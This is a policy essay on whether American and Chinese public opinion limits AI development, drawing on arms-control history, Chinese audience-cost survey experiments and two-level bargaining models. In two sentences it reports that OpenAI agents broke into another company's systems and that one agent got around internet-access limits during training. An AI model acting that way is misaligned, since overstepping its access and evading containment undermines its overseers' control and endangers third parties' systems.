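Skeptics answer that Reagan never gave the movement what it asked for. He kept building weapons, and in late 1983 the United States began placing new missiles in Western Europe despite huge protests there. His tone toward Moscow softened in January 1984, but Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), attributes this to his own growing fear of accidental nuclear war. A NATO exercise the previous November, Able Archer 83, had apparently alarmed Soviet officials, some of whom may have feared that it was cover for a real attack. Others credit the 1987 treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, mostly to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, almost three years after the movement peaked.

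Knopf and Fischer mostly explain different things. Knopf's evidence is strongest on why talks began when they did, while Fischer's is about why Reagan came to want them to succeed. The movement failed to stop the weapons, but it probably led the administration to start talks sooner. It is much harder to show that it changed what the administration was willing to sign.

### What moved Washington in 2026

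Trump's words in September 2026 suggest that he felt little pressure from public worry about AI. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," and a few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He said this five weeks before an election, when most Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

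On September 29, the day of that vow, he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It also doesn't restrain AI development, since it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

Opinion alone can't explain why the accord came when it did, because general sentiment toward AI was about the same in September as in March. The security incidents fit the timing much better. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, and on September 20 another of its agents got around limits on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

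The accord resembles what the companies had already proposed. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed to be controlled. The accord includes outside auditors, who would burden the companies less than the other proposals, but it doesn't address the pace.

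Public opinion may still have had some influence. With an election approaching and two thirds of voters expecting AI to do harm, Trump had a reason to act publicly. This would resemble 1982, when Reagan offered talks to a public that wanted a freeze. The incidents can explain why the government acted in September, and the companies' interests can explain why the accord is voluntary. Opinion might explain why Trump signed it in front of cameras, but this is a guess, since nobody has published evidence of what he or his advisers were thinking.

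Public opinion had even less to do with the companies' own pauses. OpenAI stopped some training in August and again in September, both times after its agents had gotten out of hand. Its leaders may have considered public reaction, but they would have had good reason to stop anyway. Companies also lobby for regulation as well as against it. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, while its president remained one of the largest donors to the super PAC that opposes strict ones.

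State laws are better evidence that public opinion influences leaders, or at least frees them to act. California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027. Legislators passed these laws over the objections of much of the industry, which would prefer a single federal standard, and broad public support for regulation surely made that easier. But the laws mostly require disclosure and do not cap or pause AI development, so even where leaders have followed opinion, they have done much less than a majority tells pollsters it would accept.

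After Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican since elected governor of Florida, he came out in favor of state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. He could have kept quiet, so fear of voters is a reasonable explanation, although he may believe in the policy. Brockman also canceled a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, but NDTV Profit attributes that decision to massive pushback from OpenAI's employees.

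The Democratic victory in November changes less than one might expect, because AI regulation still needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out. It would also need Trump's signature, or two thirds of both chambers to override his veto. A minority in Congress can therefore block a law that most voters want, and the industry can still get its way after losing an election by blocking legislation.

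Congress can investigate without 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. Miller and colleagues report that Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told technology executives to expect so many subpoenas that they would "need to plant new forests" for the paper. Hearings would not slow AI development by themselves, but they could keep AI in the news. If AI still ranks 11th on Pew's list after a year of hearings, it will be hard to argue that voters ranked it low only because no one had brought it up.

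## Whether Chinese opinion limits or frees Chinese leaders

Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, so most of the argument about American voters doesn't apply to them. Public opinion could still affect whether they hold AI back, and there are three rival claims about how.

The simplest view is that public opinion has no effect. Nobody can vote Xi Jinping out, so he will do what he thinks security and growth require. If this is right, officials would rarely change a policy because people complain about it.

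A more common claim is that optimism and national pride would make restraint look like surrender. When the Chinese video generator Seedance 2.0 alarmed Hollywood, a hashtag about foreigners praising it became a top trend on Chinese social media, according to The Star. The same article reports that 69% of Chinese and 35% of Americans told KPMG that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Xinhua reported the 69% figure without a source, but probably got it from KPMG. If the claim is right, a leader who slowed AI would lose support, especially if he seemed to be giving in to Washington.

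The third claim is that public trust lets leaders slow down or speed up AI as they choose. People in China report far more trust in their government than Americans do in theirs. Some Chinese parents say they let their children use AI toys because they believe the government would not permit harmful ones. If trust works this way, the public should come to support a slowdown soon after Xi announces one, and a speedup if he changes his mind.

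### When an autocrat pays for backing down

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public commitment. The political scientist James Fearon introduced the idea in 1994 to explain why some threats are believable. A president who would lose votes by bluffing has a reason not to bluff, so foreign governments take his threats more seriously.

Many researchers assumed that dictators aren't punished at home for backing down from a threat. In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that many are, because colleagues can remove a leader even where citizens can't. She said this requires three conditions. People at home must be able and willing to punish the leader together, they must think that making a threat and backing down is worse than never making it, and foreign governments must be able to see that the leader is vulnerable.

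Removing a leader is hard mainly because officials have to act together. Suppose a senior official values keeping quiet at 1 point, joining a successful attempt at 3, and joining a failed one at −7, because he would go to prison. If he thinks the attempt will succeed with probability q, joining is worth 3q − 7(1 − q), or 10q − 7, so he joins only if q is above 80%. If the leader controls the secret police and joining a failed attempt is worth −37, q must be above 95%.

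Weeks tested her argument on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She looked at how often the threatened country responded with military action, reasoning that countries resist less when they believe a threat. She estimated the chance of such a response at about 27% when the threat came from a democracy or a single-party state, and 48% when it came from a "personalist" regime, where one man controls the security forces and hands out the top jobs.

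China is a single-party state, but Xi has made it more personalist. He removed the limit on presidential terms, filled the Party's top committee with allies in 2022 and has since purged several of the country's most senior generals. The more he controls his colleagues, the less he has to fear from them if he breaks a promise, which strengthens the case that opinion doesn't matter. Ordinary citizens are not the main audience in Weeks' theory, but their anger would count if it threatened public order or showed officials that many others were also unhappy.

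Ordinary Chinese people disapprove of broken threats. For *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (2018), Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three waves in 2014 and 2015. In the first two waves, 3,261 people read about a country that invades its neighbor. One fifth read that China stayed out, and the others read that China threatened or used force and then backed down. Even when China backed down from only a verbal threat, disapproval was 12 points higher than when it stayed out.

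That result combines a difference of 5.6 points in the first wave with one of 14 points in the second. The groups in the first wave had about 200 people each, so chance could easily produce a difference of up to nine points. The combined result is more reliable, although the respondents came from an opt-in panel and were younger, better educated and more urban than the country as a whole. They mostly objected that an empty threat would damage China's reputation abroad. Many said they would express disapproval through social media, traditional media or government complaint offices.

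Beijing has made public commitments on AI, though to its own citizens rather than to an enemy. According to The Star, a government plan from August 2025 aims to spread AI through over 70% of society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Those targets are about use, so Beijing could cap the training of the most powerful models and still meet the targets with the models it has. A cap would be harder to reconcile with its 2017 goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

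An announced limit on AI would also be a commitment. Han and Fu, in *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, study what happens when leaders promise restraint in a territorial dispute and then escalate. If the public also punishes leaders for breaking that kind of promise, Xi would lose some public support for quietly abandoning a pause on AI, provided people found out.

### How far pride goes

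The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss used five surveys from 1998 to 2016 to measure what Chinese people want from foreign policy. *How hawkish is the Chinese public?* (Kelley, 2019) reports that the surveys included nearly 2,600 urban adults, 358 members of the elite, another 1,413 urban residents, 5,445 internet users and 11 rounds of interviews in Beijing. Majorities wanted more military spending and more reliance on the military, and supported sending troops to take back disputed islands.

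Weiss found that younger people may be more hawkish than their elders, and that internet users and elites were more likely than others to favor military strength. If Weeks is right about who can punish an autocrat, the finding about elites matters most, because a leader who seemed to give in to the United States would have more to fear from the elites around him than from the average citizen.

But support for tough policies is weaker than it looks. Weiss told Kelley that support for sending troops would drop by 20 percent if the question made clear that there would be fighting. *Guns and Butter in China* (2020) reports a similar result from a national online survey, in which support for military spending fell when people had to weigh it against domestic spending. Pride in AI may be just as weak. Someone who likes hearing that China is catching up with America could feel differently if catching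 up meant losing her job.

More recent surveys suggest that the Chinese public will accept compromise if it looks equal. Researchers who surveyed 2,506 mainland adults between late October 2025 and early January 2026 concluded that the public was "ready to deal but not back down" on trade with the United States, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026). China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that 57% expected a balanced agreement with low tariffs on both sides, and 29% expected big American concessions. On territory, usually a more emotional issue than trade, China Focus' *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) found that a plurality favored negotiating over claims in the South China Sea if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with Washington.

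These results support only a narrow version of the claim that restraint would look like surrender. Chinese people seem likely to resent a slowdown that only China accepts, or that follows an American threat. There is less reason to think they would resent one that both countries adopt.

Chinese officials' statements about public pressure are weak evidence of whether it limits them, because they would have reason to say it does even if it didn't. They often tell foreign governments that popular nationalism prevents them from compromising, a claim that Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes as a diplomatic weapon.

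### Which justifications raise approval

A leader can choose how to explain a retreat, and two sets of experiments tested which explanations the Chinese public accepts. For *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Johnston asked Chinese respondents in 2015 about a leader who makes concessions in a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Some respondents read no justification, and the others read one of five versions of how or why the leader backed down. Four versions raised approval above that of the group given no justification. The fifth, in which he backed down in the face of American military threats, lowered it, especially among nationalists and hawks.

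In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) ran two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. One described a hypothetical crisis and the other reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more when the government did nothing after explicitly threatening to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government never carried out. They also approved more of restraint when the government promised future success. Recalling foreign injustices against China also increased approval of the government.

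The last column of the table gives my own guess at an equivalent for AI.

| Justification | Effect on approval | What a leader slowing AI might say |
|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions instead of force | Raised it | We will press the United States by other means, such as export controls |
| China's peaceful identity | Raised it | China is a responsible AI power |
| The cost of conflict to China's development | Raised it | Uncontrolled AI would wreck the economy |
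| Mediation by the United Nations | Raised it | We are following rules that all countries agreed on |
| American military threats | Lowered it | We had no choice after the American chip restrictions |
| Success in the future | Raised it | We are slowing down now in order to lead in safe AI later |
| Past injustice by foreign powers | Raised it | No obvious equivalent |

Appeals to the United Nations and to China's peaceful identity probably carry over best to AI. Chinese diplomats already call for the UN to play a central role in governing AI, so Xi would be repeating a familiar position. The promise of future success should also be easy to adapt, since nobody could check it for years.

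The argument about development is harder to use with AI. In a dispute over islands, backing down protects growth by avoiding a war. But officials have spent years telling people that AI brings growth, so they would have to argue that some AI threatens the economy while most of it helps. That position is reasonable but takes more explaining.

History could even make restraint harder. Zilan Qian writes in Asterisk that Chinese schoolchildren learn how the Qing dynasty missed the industrial revolution and was defeated and humiliated by Europeans and Japanese. A well-known slogan, "those who fall behind get beaten" (落后就要挨打), sums up the lesson. Memories of humiliation can unite people behind a government that chooses to wait in a territorial dispute, but they are an argument against waiting in a technology race.

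The Wilson Center's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* reports that many Chinese internet users think Western countries fear China's rise and want to contain it. They would see an American demand that China stop training large models as another attempt at containment. Xi might find it easier to accept a limit if Washington did not publicly call for it.

But the baseline in Quek and Johnston's experiment was a leader who conceded without a justification. A good justification made a leader more popular than that baseline, but not necessarily as popular as a leader who stood firm. Respondents may also have hidden some disapproval, as *Do Chinese citizens conceal opposition to the CCP in surveys?* suggests, so backing down could be more unpopular than their answers indicate.

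### Complaints that officials answer

Survey experiments can't show whether officials care about disapproval. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested officials directly by sending requests for help getting welfare payments to the websites of 2,103 Chinese county governments. They randomly varied the wording. About a third of the counties answered a plain request. Hinting at collective action or threatening to complain to higher authorities raised the response rate by roughly eight to ten percentage points. Claiming to be a loyal Party member made no clear difference.

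So local officials do respond to pressure, at least when ignoring it could cause unrest or get them into trouble with their superiors. That counts against the claim that opinion never matters. But answering one person's question about welfare takes a county almost no effort, and it is a much smaller step than changing national strategy.

Public outcry over food delivery affected a national rule on algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long article, widely shared online, about delivery riders who ran red lights and rode against traffic because the platforms' software kept cutting the time allowed for deliveries. Within about a day, the delivery platform Ele.me offered customers a button to give riders five or ten extra minutes, and many people mocked the company for passing the problem to its customers. Its rival Meituan also promised riders more time.

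Regulators followed in July 2021, when several agencies told delivery platforms not to judge riders by the strictest standard an algorithm could set. National rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. One article requires platforms to protect workers' rights when algorithms assign orders and determine pay and working hours.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, traces the origins of these rules in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). He describes a process in which a real-world problem attracts attention, the Party's ideology and Xi's priorities shape how officials see it, and scholars, journalists and companies argue over solutions before ministries write the rules. The algorithm rules began with the Party's worry that news apps were taking over its power to decide what people read. The riders' story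 came later and led officials to add labor protection to a regulation the Party already wanted. On this account, the public had more influence on what the rules covered than on whether they were written.

Taxi drivers in Wuhan had less success. By mid-2024, the technology company Baidu was running hundreds of robotaxis in the city at well below ordinary taxi fares. The drivers' protest consisted mostly of complaints and a taxi company's petition, which asked the city to limit the service because it was taking work from people at the bottom. The dispute became one of the most discussed topics on Chinese social media, but the robotaxis kept running. According to The Star, state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement, and China doesn't permit independent labor unions that could have organized the drivers.

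The riders and the taxi drivers both complained about their livelihoods. The riders wanted delivery companies to treat them better, which cost those companies some money, while the taxi drivers wanted the city to hold back a technology that Beijing considers strategic. Two cases are too few to prove that this difference decided the outcomes, but it is the difference that matters for restraining technology.

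Since then, the government has paid more attention to jobs. In the August 2025 plan that set the targets for AI use, it also told officials to assess the risks to employment. In December, Beijing's labor authorities publicized an arbitration case in which a company had dismissed a map data collector because AI could do his work. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful. The following month, the state news agency reported that the government would soon release an action plan on AI and employment.

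Public opinion may be one reason for these measures, since half of Chinese workers expect AI to replace them. Officials also have their own reasons to worry about unemployment, which is close to 17% among young people according to Qian. These motives are hard to separate, since officials fear unemployment partly because of what angry, unemployed people might do. Weiss told Kelley that Chinese leaders are extremely afraid of criticism that could grow into a movement against the Party, and find it hard to predict which criticism will.

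None of this pressure was about loss of control. The riders objected to software that did what its owners wanted, and the taxi drivers objected to cars that worked well enough to compete with them. No comparable public campaign seems to have asked Beijing to make sure that people can stop an advanced AI system. Chinese leaders appear to face little public pressure in either direction on that subject.

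Most people in China would lose little from a limit on training the largest AI models, and it might prevent some job losses. The public's main objection would probably be that the United States was getting ahead.

### Zero-COVID and the speed of a reversal

If the Party can change public opinion whenever it likes, present attitudes are weak evidence of what Xi could do. The hardest case to interpret is the end of China's zero-COVID policy. For almost three years, the government had used lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine to stop every outbreak, and state media presented the policy as proof that the Party put lives first. On December 7, 2022, the government dropped most of the policy. Within days, prominent medical experts were comparing the Omicron variant to a cold.

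Infections then spread through most of the population. Some outside estimates put deaths at one to two million, far above the official count. Xi began a third term as president in March 2023, and no mass movement blamed him for the reversal. On its face, this is strong evidence that trust or control lets Chinese leaders do as they choose.

The weeks before the reversal suggest the opposite. On November 24, an apartment fire in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed lockdown barriers had kept the victims from escaping. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, where some demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper and a few called for Xi to step down. The government abandoned the policy less than two weeks later.

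Protest can't be the whole explanation either. Officials had begun to loosen the rules on November 11, before the fire. Omicron was already spreading faster than testing could track, and local governments were running out of money. A lockdown of about two months had enraged people in Shanghai that spring, yet zero-COVID continued for another half year. The protests probably affected how fast the policy ended more than whether it ended.

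When the government ended zero-COVID in December 2022, it gave people back freedoms they wanted, so that reversal doesn't show that the Party can win acceptance for a policy people dislike. Two restrictions from 2021 are closer to what restraining AI would involve. In July, Beijing banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry within months. In August, it limited online gaming for people under 18 to three hours a week. Neither restriction provoked lasting unrest, but both had some support from parents who resented the cost of tutors or the hours their children spent on games.

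These cases make me think that Xi could slow the most advanced AI work without serious trouble at home, as long as he could present it as his own decision. But *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese nationalism, concludes that the state's influence over opinion should not be exaggerated, because citizens make their own calculations about a conflict and base their support for the government on them. People would also notice if American products became much better than Chinese ones, and the government might then find it hard to defend a slowdown it had called wise.

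### An experiment on AI restraint

None of the crisis experiments asked about AI. *To war or not to war*, an article on the islands that Japan and China both claim, notes that earlier studies of how leaders justify backing down mainly covered territorial disputes. The results could be different for AI, partly because hardly anyone can tell whether a company has stopped training a model, while everyone can see who holds an island. Slowing AI might also protect people from the technology itself, whereas the only benefit of backing down over an island is peace.

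A better test would describe a Chinese decision to pause training of the most powerful AI models and randomly vary the reason given. One group of respondents would read no reason. Each of the other groups would read that the pause followed an accident in China, that the United States had agreed to the same pause, that the United Nations had recommended it, or that Washington had threatened new chip restrictions. All respondents would then rate the decision. If pride limits leaders, approval should be lowest in the group that read about the American threat. If people simply trust the government, approval should differ little between groups.

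To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, each group needs about

16 × p(1 − p)/d² people

If approval p is near 50%, detecting a difference of six points takes 16 × 0.25/0.06² ≈ 1,100 people per group, or about 5,500 for all five. Li and Chen surveyed nearly that many in their three waves, so the size is manageable. But a foreign university would probably need official permission for the questionnaire, and officials might not want the results published.

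## How each public affects bargaining between the two governments

Leaders in both countries would find a limit on AI easier to defend at home if the other country accepted it too. To reach such an agreement, leaders would have to satisfy the other government and their own country at the same time. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) calls such negotiations two-level games.

His main example is a 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Each government was divided over its own concession, and a minority that already wanted the policy used the foreign demand to win the argument at home. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant in public although he privately favored the stimulus. An official in Beijing or Washington who fears losing control of AI might use pressure from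 the other government in the same way.

A win-set is all the international agreements that a government could get accepted at home. Acceptance may require a formal vote, such as the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the US Senate, or informal cooperation from the agencies, companies or citizens the deal depends on. Authoritarian governments therefore have win-sets too. Xi's probably depends mostly on senior officials and generals, and on the public only when its anger worries them.

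### A scale from 0 to 10

Suppose possible deals are scored from 0 (no limits on AI) to 10 (very strict limits that bind both countries equally). Washington can win enough support at home for any deal from 3 to 8. Worried voters would call anything below 3 a sham, and companies and supporters of American leadership would block anything above 8. Beijing can win enough support at home for any deal from 0 to 5, so a deal that works for both governments must fall between 3 and 5.

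Changes in public opinion can move either end of a range. The numbers in the table are invented because no poll measures where the ends are.

| Change in opinion | Washington can sell | Beijing can sell | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 8 | 0 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Worried Americans reject weak deals | 6 to 10 | 0 to 5 | None |
| Worried Americans prefer a weak deal to none | 1 to 8 | 0 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
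| Americans distrust China more | 3 to 4 | 0 to 5 | 3 to 4 |
| Chinese distrust the United States more | 3 to 8 | 0 to 2 | None |

Rising American worry could make a deal easier to reach or make one impossible. Putnam argues that people accept more deals when they think they would be much worse off without one. Someone who fears extinction should therefore accept even a weak limit, unless she thinks it would take the place of a better one. If worry only raised Washington's maximum from 8 to 10, nothing would change, because Beijing would still refuse anything above 5.

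Distrust lowers the maximum, since people who expect the rival to cheat want to give up less. Inspections might raise it again.

A narrow range can also be useful in bargaining. Suppose Washington wants the strictest deal it can get and Beijing the loosest. If American negotiators convince Beijing that the Senate would reject anything below 4.5, the deal has to lie between 4.5 and 5. In the Panama Canal talks, President Carter's secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. But if the Americans insist on a minimum of 6, there will be no deal.

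### American worry as a weakness

One argument is that American worry about AI weakens Washington's bargaining position, because China has no reason to accept limits in exchange for a slowdown that American voters will soon force anyway. This argument holds only if voters would force a slowdown, Beijing expects them to, and Beijing would rather see the United States slow down alone than have both countries do so.

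Suppose Beijing values an American slowdown at 10 points, a deal that slows both countries at 6, and an unrestricted race at 2. If the chance that voters force a slowdown without a deal is w, waiting is worth

10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

Waiting beats the deal only if w is above 50%. If Xi worries that a Chinese system could escape control, he should value an American slowdown less, because the slowdown would leave that danger in place. If he valued it at 7 points instead of 10, w would have to be above 80% for waiting to beat the deal.

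The weakest premise is that American voters would force a slowdown, because nothing in the American record so far suggests that this is more than 50% likely. Some politicians want a slowdown. After Trump and Xi met in November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But Trump could veto a pause, and he kept promoting data centers after the midterms.

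### American worry as a guarantee

The opposite argument is that American worry makes Washington's promises easier to believe. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break a deal, from involuntary defection, in which it wants to keep its word but cannot get the deal accepted at home. Other governments are wary of American promises because 34 senators can block a treaty. Worried voters could reduce the risk of both kinds of defection by punishing a president who broke a treaty and by making senators reluctant to block one.

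It is doubtful that American voters would punish a president for leaving an AI deal with China. Hardly any Americans name technology as the country's most important problem, and a president who wanted to leave could say that China had cheated first. Voters who distrust China might well believe it.

A government can also keep a promise that has little public support. Carter's Bonn pledge on oil prices was politically damaging at home, and the Germans and Japanese had carried out their parts of the deal more than six months before he acted, so he could have accepted their concessions and done nothing. Putnam thinks he kept his word partly because breaking it would have caused serious political and diplomatic harm.

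Both arguments about American worry assume that it strongly influences policy. Voters who could hold a president to a deal might also be able to slow AI without one, and Washington would then gain credibility but lose leverage. If AI barely affects how Americans vote, neither argument works, and their worry makes little difference to the bargaining. The evidence from the midterms is closer to AI barely affecting votes, at least for national policy.

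### What Chinese optimism does for Beijing

Chinese optimism about AI could give Beijing an excuse to reject strict limits. Xi could tell Trump that he would like to accept them but that his people, who expect AI to improve their lives, would tolerate only weaker ones. This would work only if the optimistic public also opposed strict limits, Xi could not overcome that opposition, and Washington believed that he couldn't.

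Washington probably wouldn't believe Beijing if it said public opinion prevented it from making concessions, since Beijing has shut down most of a tutoring industry and limited children's gaming without lasting unrest. High trust in government makes the claim even less convincing. Putnam suggests that an Argentine president with weak support at home should get better terms from foreign creditors than a Mexican president with strong support. By the same logic, a leader who seems able to get any agreement accepted at home will face demands for more concessions.

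The Chinese public's optimism about AI might instead hurt Beijing by making its promises less credible. An enthusiastic public would have little reason to object if the government secretly resumed training large models after agreeing to stop, so Washington might expect Beijing to cheat. The premises are that promises are credible only if people at home would punish a breach, that the Chinese public would not, and that no one else in China would either.

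The weakest premise is that only people at home can make a government keep its promises. Ordinary citizens could hardly tell whether a company had resumed training. Inspectors might be able to, and Beijing would have to consider how Washington would respond to cheating. Putnam notes that governments are much less tempted to break a deal when they expect to keep dealing with each other. China and the United States have years of negotiations ahead over trade, chips and nuclear weapons.

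### Polls as political argument

Chinese state media have used both publics' opinions to make a political case. In July 2026, a commentary in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, cited the Gallup and Bentley survey in which 39% of Americans said AI does more harm than good and 9% said it does more good than harm. The commentary's author, a reporter, concluded that the challenges facing American AI are "rooted at home" and that Washington could not solve them by raising barriers against foreign technology.

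The figures show that many Americans dislike AI, but not whether trade barriers are a good idea. The commentary also leaves out the roughly half of respondents who chose neither answer. Americans can distrust AI and still want to keep advanced chips out of China, as 71% seemed to when the AI Policy Institute asked about Nvidia's sales.

Xinhua released its video on Chinese optimism on September 6, less than three weeks before Xi arrived in Washington. It suggested three reasons for the optimism: practical benefits in daily life, stronger legal safeguards, and a society used to rapid change. All three reflect well on China. They may be partly right, but the 69% figure can't confirm them because it doesn't measure people's reasons. The video's summary doesn't mention censorship or the fear of being left behind.

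American opponents of regulation can also use the Chinese figures to argue that a country whose people welcome AI will adopt it faster, so the United States can't risk rules that slow it down. But Chinese respondents want AI regulated about as much as Americans do, which weakens this argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a different case in November that doesn't depend on how Chinese people feel about AI. According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), he said American companies must stay ahead to defend the country against dangerous foreign models, most of them Chinese.

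### The US–China AI dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Officials held the first dialogue in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

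The two governments announced a continuing dialogue later that month, when Xi visited Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The governments would "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in November, and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

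Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA reports that this was not in any written statement from the meeting. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the day after the meeting but gave no details. It is unclear whether officials held a separate November session of the dialogue.

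Neither government appears to have cited public opinion as a reason for any of this. Bessent said the dialogue would protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Xi spoke of security risks. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) mentions voters' opposition to data centers alongside the guardrails, but Trump did not present the guardrails as a response to voters. At the same briefing, he urged communities to accept data centers and make the companies pay.

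The silence is weak evidence that opinion played no part, because leaders seldom admit to following polls. They often complain about pressure at home when resisting a demand, but an agreement to exchange views requires very little of them. On the scale from 0 to 10, the September agreement would be close to 0, below the 3 that Washington needed in the example. So either Americans will accept a weaker deal than the example assumed, or they don't regard talks as a deal.

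Frudd reports that after Shenzhen, Trump was open to "reasonable" rules but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value." If he meant it, investors may have more influence than worried voters on how strict a deal Washington can accept.

Combining AI with other issues could widen both ranges. A soybean farmer in Iowa who has no opinion on training limits might support a deal that also lowered Chinese tariffs. The September summit produced an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but there is no public sign that either side traded AI commitments for it. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told AFP that keeping disputes such as chip exports in separate meetings might help the AI talks.

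### Reading a government's plans from its public's mood

In Shenzhen, Xi sounded more cautious about AI than Trump, even though the Chinese public is more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In his meeting with Trump, Xi asked the United States to help keep AI under human control. At a session of Asia-Pacific leaders the same day, Trump said that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

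Public statements are poor evidence of plans too. In VOA's report on the Shenzhen meeting, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments were discussing guardrails in September while Trump was rejecting them in public.

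The timing of policy changes is also evidence against inferring a government's plans from polls. The Chinese public was about as optimistic about AI in 2022 as in 2026, yet Beijing agreed to a regular AI dialogue only in 2026. American sentiment barely changed between March and September 2026, but by November Trump had gone from rejecting guardrails to announcing joint ones.

Mistakes of this kind could prevent a deal that both countries would accept. If Washington took the Chinese public's enthusiasm for AI as proof that Beijing could not persuade its public to accept a limit above 2, it would never propose a limit of 4, even if Beijing would have agreed to one. Proposing the limit in private would be a better way to find out whether Beijing would accept it than reading another poll.
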